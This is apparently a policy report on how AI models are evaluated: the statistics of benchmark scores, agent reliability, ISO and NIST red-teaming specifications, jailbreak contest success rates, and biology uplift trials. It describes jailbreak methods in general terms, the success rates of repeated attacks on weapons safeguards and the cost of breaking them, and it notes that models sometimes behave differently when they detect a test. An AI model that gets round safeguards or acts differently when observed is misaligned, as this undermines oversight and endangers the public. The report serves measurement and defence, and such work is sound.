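| Agent tests | Tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps | Many of the same practices apply, but agents raise further problems that other documents cover in more depth |
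| Expert assessment | Specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level | No specific reason |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | No specific reason |
| Uplift studies | How much a model improves what people can do | Refers readers to guidance from RAND, a research institute |
| Open-world evaluations | Long tasks in realistic, loosely controlled settings | An emerging field, with a reference to further reading |
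| Building new tests | Writing the questions and scoring rules | The guide is for people who use existing tests |
| Interpretation | Working out what the results mean | No specific reason |

The network's general reason for leaving out the subjects in this table is that new outside evaluators will probably start with automated tests, so it started there too. It may cover the other subjects later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will pay particular attention to agents next. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has since provided draft guidance on uplift studies. Whether a method is covered in the network's guide or has its own draft guidance is therefore only weak evidence of how mature it is.

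The members could not answer some of the questions they took up. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The network tells evaluators to report any output in which a model mentions being tested, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and measuring that is still a research problem. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, lists eight broad principles the members agreed on, such as stating objectives in advance and including estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model alone, or whether evaluators should begin with a theory of how an ability could lead to harm.

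The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, which matters most for anyone who wants to base regulation on benchmark scores. The evaluator in the example could follow the guide perfectly and find that the model catches 80% of the mistakes in laboratory protocols, but would not learn from it whether that is alarming.

NIST covers interpretation in another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Corporate Compliance Insights lists the stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate, and warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. NIST intends organisations to customise the method, which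 makes sense for a hospital choosing software, but two organisations could follow it faithfully and end up with tests that have almost nothing in common.

### Telling 80% from 84%

Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 questions right, or 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. A rival gets 168 right, or 84%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the rival's lead runs from about −3.5 to +11.5 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. We would need about 1,400 questions to detect a true gap of 4 points four times out of five.

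Both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. Only the questions that exactly one model got right help to separate them. There would be about 59 of these if the results were independent, but models tend to miss the same questions, so the real number is probably lower. Suppose the rival got 10 questions right that the first model missed, and missed 2 that the first model got right. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The standard error of the difference would also fall to 1.7 points. If the split were 28 to 20, the lead would still be 4 points, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

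This comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs the results for each question. Readers can't run it on two system cards that give only totals, so NIST's suggestion to publish item-level results is useful.

### These questions, or questions like them

The standard error above depends on an assumption that evaluators often don't state. Someone who reports 80% may mean that the model answered 80% of these 200 questions correctly, or that it would answer 80% of all similar questions correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy*.

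An invented case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the model always gets 140 of the questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 80%, but the standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error after one run | After ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
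| Accuracy on similar questions in general | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

Repeating the test averages out the model's luck on the 40 uncertain questions, but only adding more questions can make up for a sample that happened to contain too many easy ones. The usual formula gives 2.8 points, which is right for generalised accuracy but too high for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tried a different way of estimating generalised accuracy, with generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, if p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, then

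log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. This adds an assumption, but it lets the evaluator get more information from the same answers.

They applied this to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that the different methods gave similar scores for each model on GPQA-Diamond. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of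 questions, so one model can rank above another on a leaderboard without good evidence that it is better at that kind of question.

The method can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether logical statements are valid. That average doesn't show how the tasks differed. On the table problems, the models tended to answer any given question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, difficulty was more even and the models were less consistent.

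The narrower intervals are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, although the method offers some ways of checking those assumptions. "Similar questions" is also a limited population, so even a perfect estimate of generalised accuracy on exam questions would not show how well the model would perform in a laboratory.

### Precise scores that mislead

Confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for several other common problems. One is contamination, the overlap between a test and the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a third of the questions and can solve 70% of the rest, it will score 80% (1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3). Another team that repeats the test will also get about 80%, and both will overestimate the model's ability by about 10 points.

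Keeping the test questions secret helps, and in July NIST started a programme that does this, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers can volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on datasets that the developers never see. Researchers can also contribute datasets and find out how leading models perform on them. The programme will grow in four phases, starting with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video analysis. NIST warned against reading much into early results, because a handful of datasets can't predict performance across all real applications.

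Outsiders can't check a blind test for ambiguous questions or wrong answers, so they have to trust whoever holds it. Blind testing also doesn't prevent saturation, the point at which the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. On a 200-question test, scores of 98% and 99% differ by two questions, which a few errors in the answer key could explain. A saturated test of a dangerous ability still shows that the model is at least that capable, but not how much further its ability goes. The network tells people who test frontier models to pay special attention to saturation when they choose a benchmark.

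Harder tests often need longer answers that a program can't simply match against an answer key, so evaluators commonly use another language model to grade them. The network wants evaluators to check the model's grades against human grades on a representative sample. It also suggests several ways to improve reliability, including prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human grades to correct many machine grades.

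Suppose a machine grader passes 82% of 1,000 answers. People regrade 100 of them and pass 74, while the machine passed 80 of the same 100. The machine's pass rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected score is 76%. If the machine and the people disagreed on 10 of the 100 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 from the human grades alone. The correction is useful, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-graded sample, so grading more answers by machine alone would reduce it only slightly.

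All this assumes that the human graders are right. The FAR.AI account also mentions benchmarks on which models now outperform the expert graders. When a model and a human disagree on those benchmarks, we can no longer tell from the disagreement which one is wrong.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task, such as changing a customer's booking. Its average score can hide how unreliable it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, splits reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The study defines twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models on two benchmarks.

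Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over several runs. Two agents can both average 70% and differ widely on this measure. If one always solves the same seven tasks out of ten, it gets a perfect 1. If the other has a 70% chance on every task, it gets 0.16, and it succeeds five times in a row on a given task only about 17% of the time. The first agent is much easier to work with, because people can learn which three tasks not to give it.

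With few runs per task, chance makes the formula overstate an agent's consistency. The second agent would score about 0.33 on average with five runs per task, the number the Princeton group used, and about 0.18 with fifty. A standard would have to fix the number of runs or correct for it. Otherwise, two laboratories could get quite different results from the same agent.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. They add in their comment on NIST's draft that agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when someone merely reworded a request. The analysis used more than 500 benchmark runs and 14 models dating from early 2024 to late 2025, so the finding may not hold for current models. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas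 the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Their safety score is harder to use. It multiplies the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracts the result from 1. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. Testing for rare failures also takes many tasks. If an agent completed 3,000 tasks without a serious violation, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that its rate of serious violations is below about one in 1,000.

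Rankings of agents are fragile as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time, the grader and the choice of held-back tasks.

### Where two careful teams would agree

Running tests, logging them and calculating basic statistics come closest to being repeatable. If two teams use the same questions, code, settings and model version, their scores should agree within the expected error, and their logs should help them explain any larger gap. Machine grading can be repeatable too, as long as both teams use the same grader and instructions. This gets harder over the years because companies retire old models.

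Evaluations are not reliably repeatable where the guides call for judgement. Two teams asked to test "biology ability" may choose different benchmarks, or may elicit different performance from the model on the same benchmark. For these steps, the instructions are mostly to document and justify the choices made, with no standard for how good the justification must be.

Validity is still unresolved, both in choosing what to measure and in interpreting the result. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid outside the test, but the network's guide mainly offers ways to argue for this, such as comparing the test questions with real uses. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that agreed best practice could inform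 formal standards later.

NIST's results show that people can easily misjudge what a test measures. GPQA-Diamond labels its questions by difficulty, but those labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for models than for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an evaluator who selected the "expert" questions to identify the most capable model could be selecting questions almost at random.

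## Red-teaming: a draft ISO specification and the problem of comparing results

Developers use red-teaming to test how well their safeguards hold up against someone who, for example, rephrases a refused request for help with a weapon and tries again. Benchmarks don't test this because their questions stay the same whatever the model answers. ISO and IEC are preparing two specifications that cover red-teaming, and NIST has drafted a vocabulary for it. These should make exercises easier to describe and audit, but they won't define how much red-teaming is enough or what result is good enough. The usual measure of a result, the attack success rate, also means something different in almost every exercise.

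### Experts, crowds and programs

A developer can hire a few specialists in, say, chemistry or hacking to spend days or weeks testing one model. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes such a team at AISI, which has tested safeguards with most of the frontier developers over two years. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which keep working through a whole harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Experts can judge whether an answer would really help someone, but they are scarce and expensive, and a different team might find different weaknesses.

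Crowds offer more variety. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack anonymised models for prize money. It has held 19 contests since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and has paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website with the company's test results. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a new version with $300,000 in prizes opened in October and focuses on agents. Anthropic instead lets security researchers submit jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on an ongoing basis through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws.

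Automated attacks cost the least. One model can write thousands of attacks on another, or a developer can replay a stored collection on every new release. Replaying is easy to repeat, but it is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's notice of one of the two ISO/IEC projects, makes roughly the same distinction, describing red-teaming as adversarial and dynamic, and benchmarking as comparing results with a target fixed in advance. Gray Swan does both, collecting new attacks through its contests and then using them to test later models.

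Red-teaming results also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or the whole system, including the filters, account checks and monitoring that the company runs around it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, so a test of the bare model would give one result for both, while tests of the two systems could give very different results. Testing the bare model shows what people could get if the filters failed, and testing the system shows what a customer could get today. A success rate for "the model" is close to meaningless unless the developer specifies which of the two the testers attacked.

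### From threat model to retest

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the filters on a new model would stop a criminal with little hacking skill from getting a working attack program. The red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model, which describes what the attackers the developer is worried about want, what they already know, what access they have, and how much time and money they would spend. The developer uses the threat model to set the scope, which names the model version and the filters, lists the goals that testers should pursue, and rules out anything that could damage real systems.

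The company then has to define success, preferably before testing starts. In Scale AI's guide *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) consider this especially important for code, because programming is one of the most common legitimate uses of AI. They score the user's request separately from the model's reply, so a vague reply to an alarming request ranks below a complete reply. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so that a developer can't get a perfect result by blocking everything.

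The next step is to choose the testers and decide what access they get. Testers who can see how a filter works will usually break it sooner than those who can't, so the number of hours worked is hard to interpret without a record of what the testers knew. The testers log every prompt and reply. People or programs then judge which attempts succeeded, and the company ranks the successes by severity.

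The last step is to fix the problems and test again. Replaying a successful attack shows only that the system now resists that attack, so the testers should also try variations and new ideas. They should repeat a set of harmless requests too, since a broader filter blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Two companies may reasonably disagree about how much legitimate work to block in order to stop more attacks.

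### Two specifications and a vocabulary

The first of the two ISO/IEC projects is part 7 of *Testing of AI*, numbered 42119-7. ISO/IEC describe it as technology-agnostic guidance on red-teaming for all types of AI system. It will cover:

- definitions and terms
- how to identify risks, objectives and the routes an attacker might take
- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise
- procedures for documenting and reporting what the testers find
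- where red-teaming belongs in the life of an AI system

The methods will follow the ISO/IEC 29119 software-testing series where appropriate, which the overview of AI testing also relies on. That makes sense, because testers can plan tests, log them and report defects in much the same way when the defect is a jailbreak. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, assigns the work to a joint group of the committees for AI and for software engineering.

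The project is at an early stage. ISO/IEC registered it on 15 April 2025, and DIN still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026. The finished document may not set any requirements for developers. A Technical Specification can include them, but the official scope of part 7 mentions only guidance.

Part 8 (42119-8) does mention requirements. It concerns the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that take in and return text, and it will cover red-teaming among other methods. It isn't a standard yet, although EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), an announcement by the government agency that co-hosted the committee's April meeting, presents Singapore's proposal as the first international standard of its kind. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives a starting date of 12 September 2025, and ISO lists the project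 at the same stage as part 7, with a draft from the working group.

The case for part 8 is that companies and governments test inconsistently. According to BSI, a shared method would make results reproducible and easier to compare. But the proposal excludes "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts, and it is hard to see how it can achieve those aims without them. One team could cover every listed concern with 200 prompts and another with 20,000. Both would comply, but nobody could sensibly compare their success rates.

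Part 8 is also narrower than current practice. It covers attacks made through prompts, but not tampering with the training data. It is also written for text-to-text systems, a description that only partly fits agents that run code or move money, and the contests now focus on agents.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes a glossary and a new index of attacks on agents. NIST is already revising the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) produced for it under the same title last year. This is probably good, since new kinds of attack need names, but any standard that refers to the taxonomy will have to specify the edition.

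NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides. If two developers use its terms to describe their testers' knowledge and access, readers can at least tell whether the exercises were similar. Neither the taxonomy nor, judging by their published scopes, the two ISO/IEC projects would set a minimum result for models.

### One contest, several success rates

A red-teaming contest from spring 2025 shows how much the success rate depends on what is counted. Gray Swan and AISI invited people to make 22 AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, and nearly 2,000 took part, according to Croft. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk that appears to describe the same contest, reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. It also reports a success rate of 100%, because the participants broke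 every agent.

The 3.4% measures how often a typical attempt works, while the 100% indicates whether any of the agents was secure. Developers' results are hard to compare when one publishes the first kind of figure and a rival publishes the second.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in published research. By its test, a comparison is fair only if both success rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each rate estimates its quantity accurately. In one study it examines, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of the forbidden requests and an established one on 31%, but the new method got 392 tries at each request and the established one got a single try. With 392 tries, a method that works on only 1% of tries would succeed on 98% of requests.

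They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly forbidden requests, unaltered, to an older open model 50 times each. At one setting, the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best specialised method reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries.

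The choice of requests also matters. Some of the 160 were hardly forbidden, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, and they considered seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A model that answered all ten would score as dangerous, even though by their count only one answer clearly broke the policy.

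A judge, often another model, then classifies each reply as a successful attack or a harmless reply. Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On system A, it correctly flags 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The reported success rate is then 46% for A (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16) and 60% for B (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30). The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point gap. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report its errors separately for each system and each attack method.

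People disagree about successes too. In June 2026 there was a dispute over whether a reported way round Fable 5's filters was serious. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moussouris, a security researcher, called it "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published an early draft of one. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

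- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers can find it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic's staff can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

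This is better than counting every success equally, but the level can change even if the model doesn't. In Anthropic's example, an attacker gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Finally, an average over attackers doesn't show how much they differ. In one tally on Gray Swan's site, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and only 1,179 people ever broke one. A company could get a lower success rate by recruiting more people like the other 3,329.

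### From 1.4% to 51%

Gray Swan's November results show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The company tests how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

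| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | More than 99.9% |

So a success rate that sounds negligible for one attempt becomes about a 50% chance after 50 attempts, which might take someone an evening. The gap between the models also narrows with more attempts. Gemini 4 Neon is four times as easy to break with one attempt, less than twice as easy with 50, and hardly any easier with 200. The claim that one model is "four times safer" is therefore true only for attackers who stop after one attempt.

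Real attempts aren't independent, however, partly because some requests are much easier to get past the safeguards than others. Suppose the 1.4% came from 50 different requests, of which 49 never worked and one worked 70% of the time. Fifty attempts at each would break only one request, or 2% of them, instead of 51%. This case is extreme, but any such unevenness lowers the figure, because the extra attempts go mostly to requests that almost never work or have already worked. For an attacker who picks one request at random, sticks with it and learns nothing between attempts, 51% is an upper limit.

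Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. At most of the settings they tried, a single attempt worked about 20% of the time on average. But at some settings the successes were spread over more of the requests, so a much larger share of requests worked at least once in 49 attempts.

But attackers learn, which pushes the figure up. A refusal can give them an idea of what to change. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and everyone who copies it starts with a far better chance than 1.4%. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* estimated that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so a method found on one company's product may work on another's.

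The developer's reactions lower it again. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may never allow a fiftieth attempt, and it can fix a vulnerability once it notices people exploiting it.

The 51% figure is therefore probably too high for a casual user who tries the same thing repeatedly, but it may be much too low for a skilled attacker who adapts and has several accounts, and the skilled attacker is more worrying. The figure does not measure the chance that either of them ends up with a weapon, since a reply can count as a success and still be wrong, incomplete or available in a library.

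### What the large exercises found

Most of the large exercises since early 2025 have reported their results in different units:

| Exercise | Scale | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and AISI contest, March–April 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | 22 | 3.4% of attempts succeeded; every agent was broken |
| Gray Swan contest with a stricter definition of success | 64,844 submissions | 8 | 6.8% of submissions succeeded |
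| FAR.AI leaderboard, July 2026 | Measured by cost to the attacker | 4 | Two held; two broke for under $300 each |
| Gray Swan Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 12-day public contest | 24 | 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt, depending on the model |
| Oathout and colleagues, November 2026 | 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse | Open and closed | Under 1% for the two best, 44% for the leading open-weight model |

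The second row is the oddest because its success rate is twice that of the first, even though Gray Swan made success harder in that contest by requiring an attack to work in every one of several test cases. The rate is probably higher because people experimented first and submitted only what seemed to work. The models produced 606,345 replies in the contest, and the 4,389 successes are 0.7% of those.

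Figures from within one exercise are more informative. The 24 models in the November contest faced the same event, rules and prizes, so the gap between 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is very unlikely to be a counting artifact. Oathout and colleagues found a similarly wide gap on a fixed set of prompts, where every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. We can be fairly confident that safeguards differ a lot between models, even though we can't directly compare numbers from different rows of the table.

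*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas FAR.AI's testers failed to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is more useful than a percentage because readers can judge who could afford an attack, and almost anyone can find $300. Better testers might pay less, though, or succeed where FAR.AI's did not.

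Government tests suggest caution about that word. According to Davies, AISI's specialists had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, including systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found that jailbreaking was getting much harder, by a factor of about 40 in one comparison. Safeguards that take experts many hours to break still keep out most of the people who might otherwise try.

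### Security theatre, or a branch of an older trade

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of red-teaming. The researchers examined industry cases and a large body of research, and found that people used the term for exercises with different purposes, targets, testers and consequences, and that the purpose was often vague. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, a display that reassures people without protecting them. They still saw some value in it, and listed questions that anyone planning an exercise should answer.

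The reply is that red-teaming has long worked elsewhere. For decades, companies have hired people to break into their networks. These teams normally imitate a particular kind of adversary, agree on written rules of engagement, and report to someone responsible for fixing what they find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of this work and should adopt its discipline. The two positions are closer than they sound, because several of these researchers also worked on the 2024 paper and the critics mostly wanted AI companies to be more like good security teams.

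A law can require this kind of testing without setting a pass mark, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does in finance. Since January 2025, it has required the more important financial firms to have experienced testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. The detailed rules require the active part of the test to last at least twelve weeks. Afterwards, the firm sends the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them.

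The comparison has limits. A network tester knows when they have reached the payment system, but people can disagree at length about whether a model's reply was harmful. Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix. Software companies can usually patch a flaw, whereas a model trained to refuse one attack may still be vulnerable to a slightly different version. Sinha and colleagues accept that many flaws in AI systems can't be patched in the usual sense.

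The charge of theatre seems wrong when red-teaming is used to find weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate, and the company can do something about it. The 40-fold increase in effort suggests that companies have been improving their safeguards, although it doesn't show how much red-teaming contributed. An exercise that finds nothing is much weaker evidence about a model's safety. A developer who cites one as proof of safety without describing who the attackers were, how long they worked and what they were trying to achieve deserves the criticism.

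### What a rule could require

The parts of red-teaming that come from older security work are ready for requirements now. An auditor could check each of the following from documents:

| Component | What a rule could require | How a developer could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written threat model, and the exact version, filters and goals | Choose goals that the model already refuses reliably |
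| Staffing | Outside testers with relevant experience, a minimum number of hours, and a statement of their access | Hire people with good credentials and little talent for this work |
| Records | A log of every attempt, including failures, kept for a fixed period | Do the revealing experiments before the official start |
| Retests | New attacks after each fix, by people who didn't design it, plus a set of harmless requests | Retest narrowly |

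Such rules are still worth pursuing despite the workarounds in the last column. Each workaround leaves traces that a competent auditor might notice, and the same tricks are available in finance. Part 7 should help by giving everyone the same terms for these steps, though the committee would have to write requirements, not just guidance.

FAR.AI has proposed going further with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a shared list of defences that developers already use. Outsiders could check whether a company has a defence much more easily than they could judge whether it is good enough. If the two models that broke for under $300 lacked defences that their rivals had, such a list would also have prevented some of the cheapest attacks. The list would need frequent updates and could only set a minimum.

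Comparable results will take longer to achieve. Two competent teams following the same instructions will often find different vulnerabilities, which is partly why companies hire more than one, so red-teaming results are inherently hard to reproduce. If a rule made each developer publish an attack success rate, the figures should not be used to rank models. A regulator who wants a ranking would do better to test all the models in one exercise, with the same attackers, budget and goals, and to check the judge's errors on each model. Even then, the ranking would go out of date as people invented new attacks.

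Nobody yet knows how to tell when a developer has done enough. If an agent does many randomly chosen tasks without a serious violation, we can put an upper limit on its failure rate. We can't do the same with 3,000 failed attacks, because they are not a random sample of the attacks people will think of next month. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, probably offers the most promising approach. They consider existing evidence on safeguards fragmented and hard to connect to real decisions. They propose that the developer use red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then put that estimate into a model of how much harm people could do with the AI's help. If evasion takes an expert 200 hours, most would-be attackers give up and the remaining risk may be acceptable.

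That turns the vague question of whether testing was enough into a calculation that others can dispute. The calculation also requires three numbers that red-teaming can't supply: how many people would try, how soon they would give up, and how much the model would help those who persisted.

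## Trials that measure how much a model helps people do dangerous work

Researchers can try to measure how much a model would help someone who gets past its safeguards. In an uplift trial, they recruit people, assign them at random to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same tasks. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, for example by being better with computers.

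The name takes a positive result for granted. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies find that AI doesn't improve people's performance. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the design that medicine uses to test drugs.)

Researchers can also report the same difference in several ways. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The model also makes success three times as likely, and it multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.4. Anyone comparing two trials has to check which figure each one uses.

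### Why question sets are no longer enough

Most public multiple-choice tests of the relevant biology no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but have since clearly overtaken them and are approaching perfect scores on most of these tests. Scores were further from the maximum on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, but the leading model still did better than 94% of expert virologists, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

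A perfect score also wouldn't show whether a model helps people do dangerous work, because a beginner still has to think of the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. Anthropic gives similar reasons for running trials. It wants tests that involve real people, closely resemble the threat, and compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

The argument for trials with people is weaker for hacking, because an attack on a network happens entirely on computers. A developer can let a model attack a test network by itself and see whether it gets in. A trial with people shows only whether a criminal with little skill does better with the model's help. Researchers have concentrated on biology so far. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and six were mainly about biology, more than any other subject.

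### Planning, computer work and laboratory work

In studies with models from 2025, Anthropic tested planning, Zhang and colleagues tested work at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work.

| Study | People | Work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to two days | Much higher scores with the newest Claude models |
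| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks | Up to 13 hours | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus | Eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's ratings of AI companies, describes how Anthropic set up its trial. The company hired participants through two contractors. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, made substantially fewer critical errors, according to a passage from Anthropic reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues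 claims about AI.

Zhang and colleagues say this result contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But the trial didn't show that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether it did, and that its policy requires stronger protection unless it can establish that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Under this policy, a small and imprecise trial leads to more caution, whereas the same trial might have changed nothing if the policy had required proof of danger.

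The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it rated, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This probably understates the developers' interest a little, since OpenAI had published an early study of this kind in January 2024.

In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The study was only partly randomised. It assigned 47 people with science and programming backgrounds at random, while another ten alternated between working with and without models. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken without AI.

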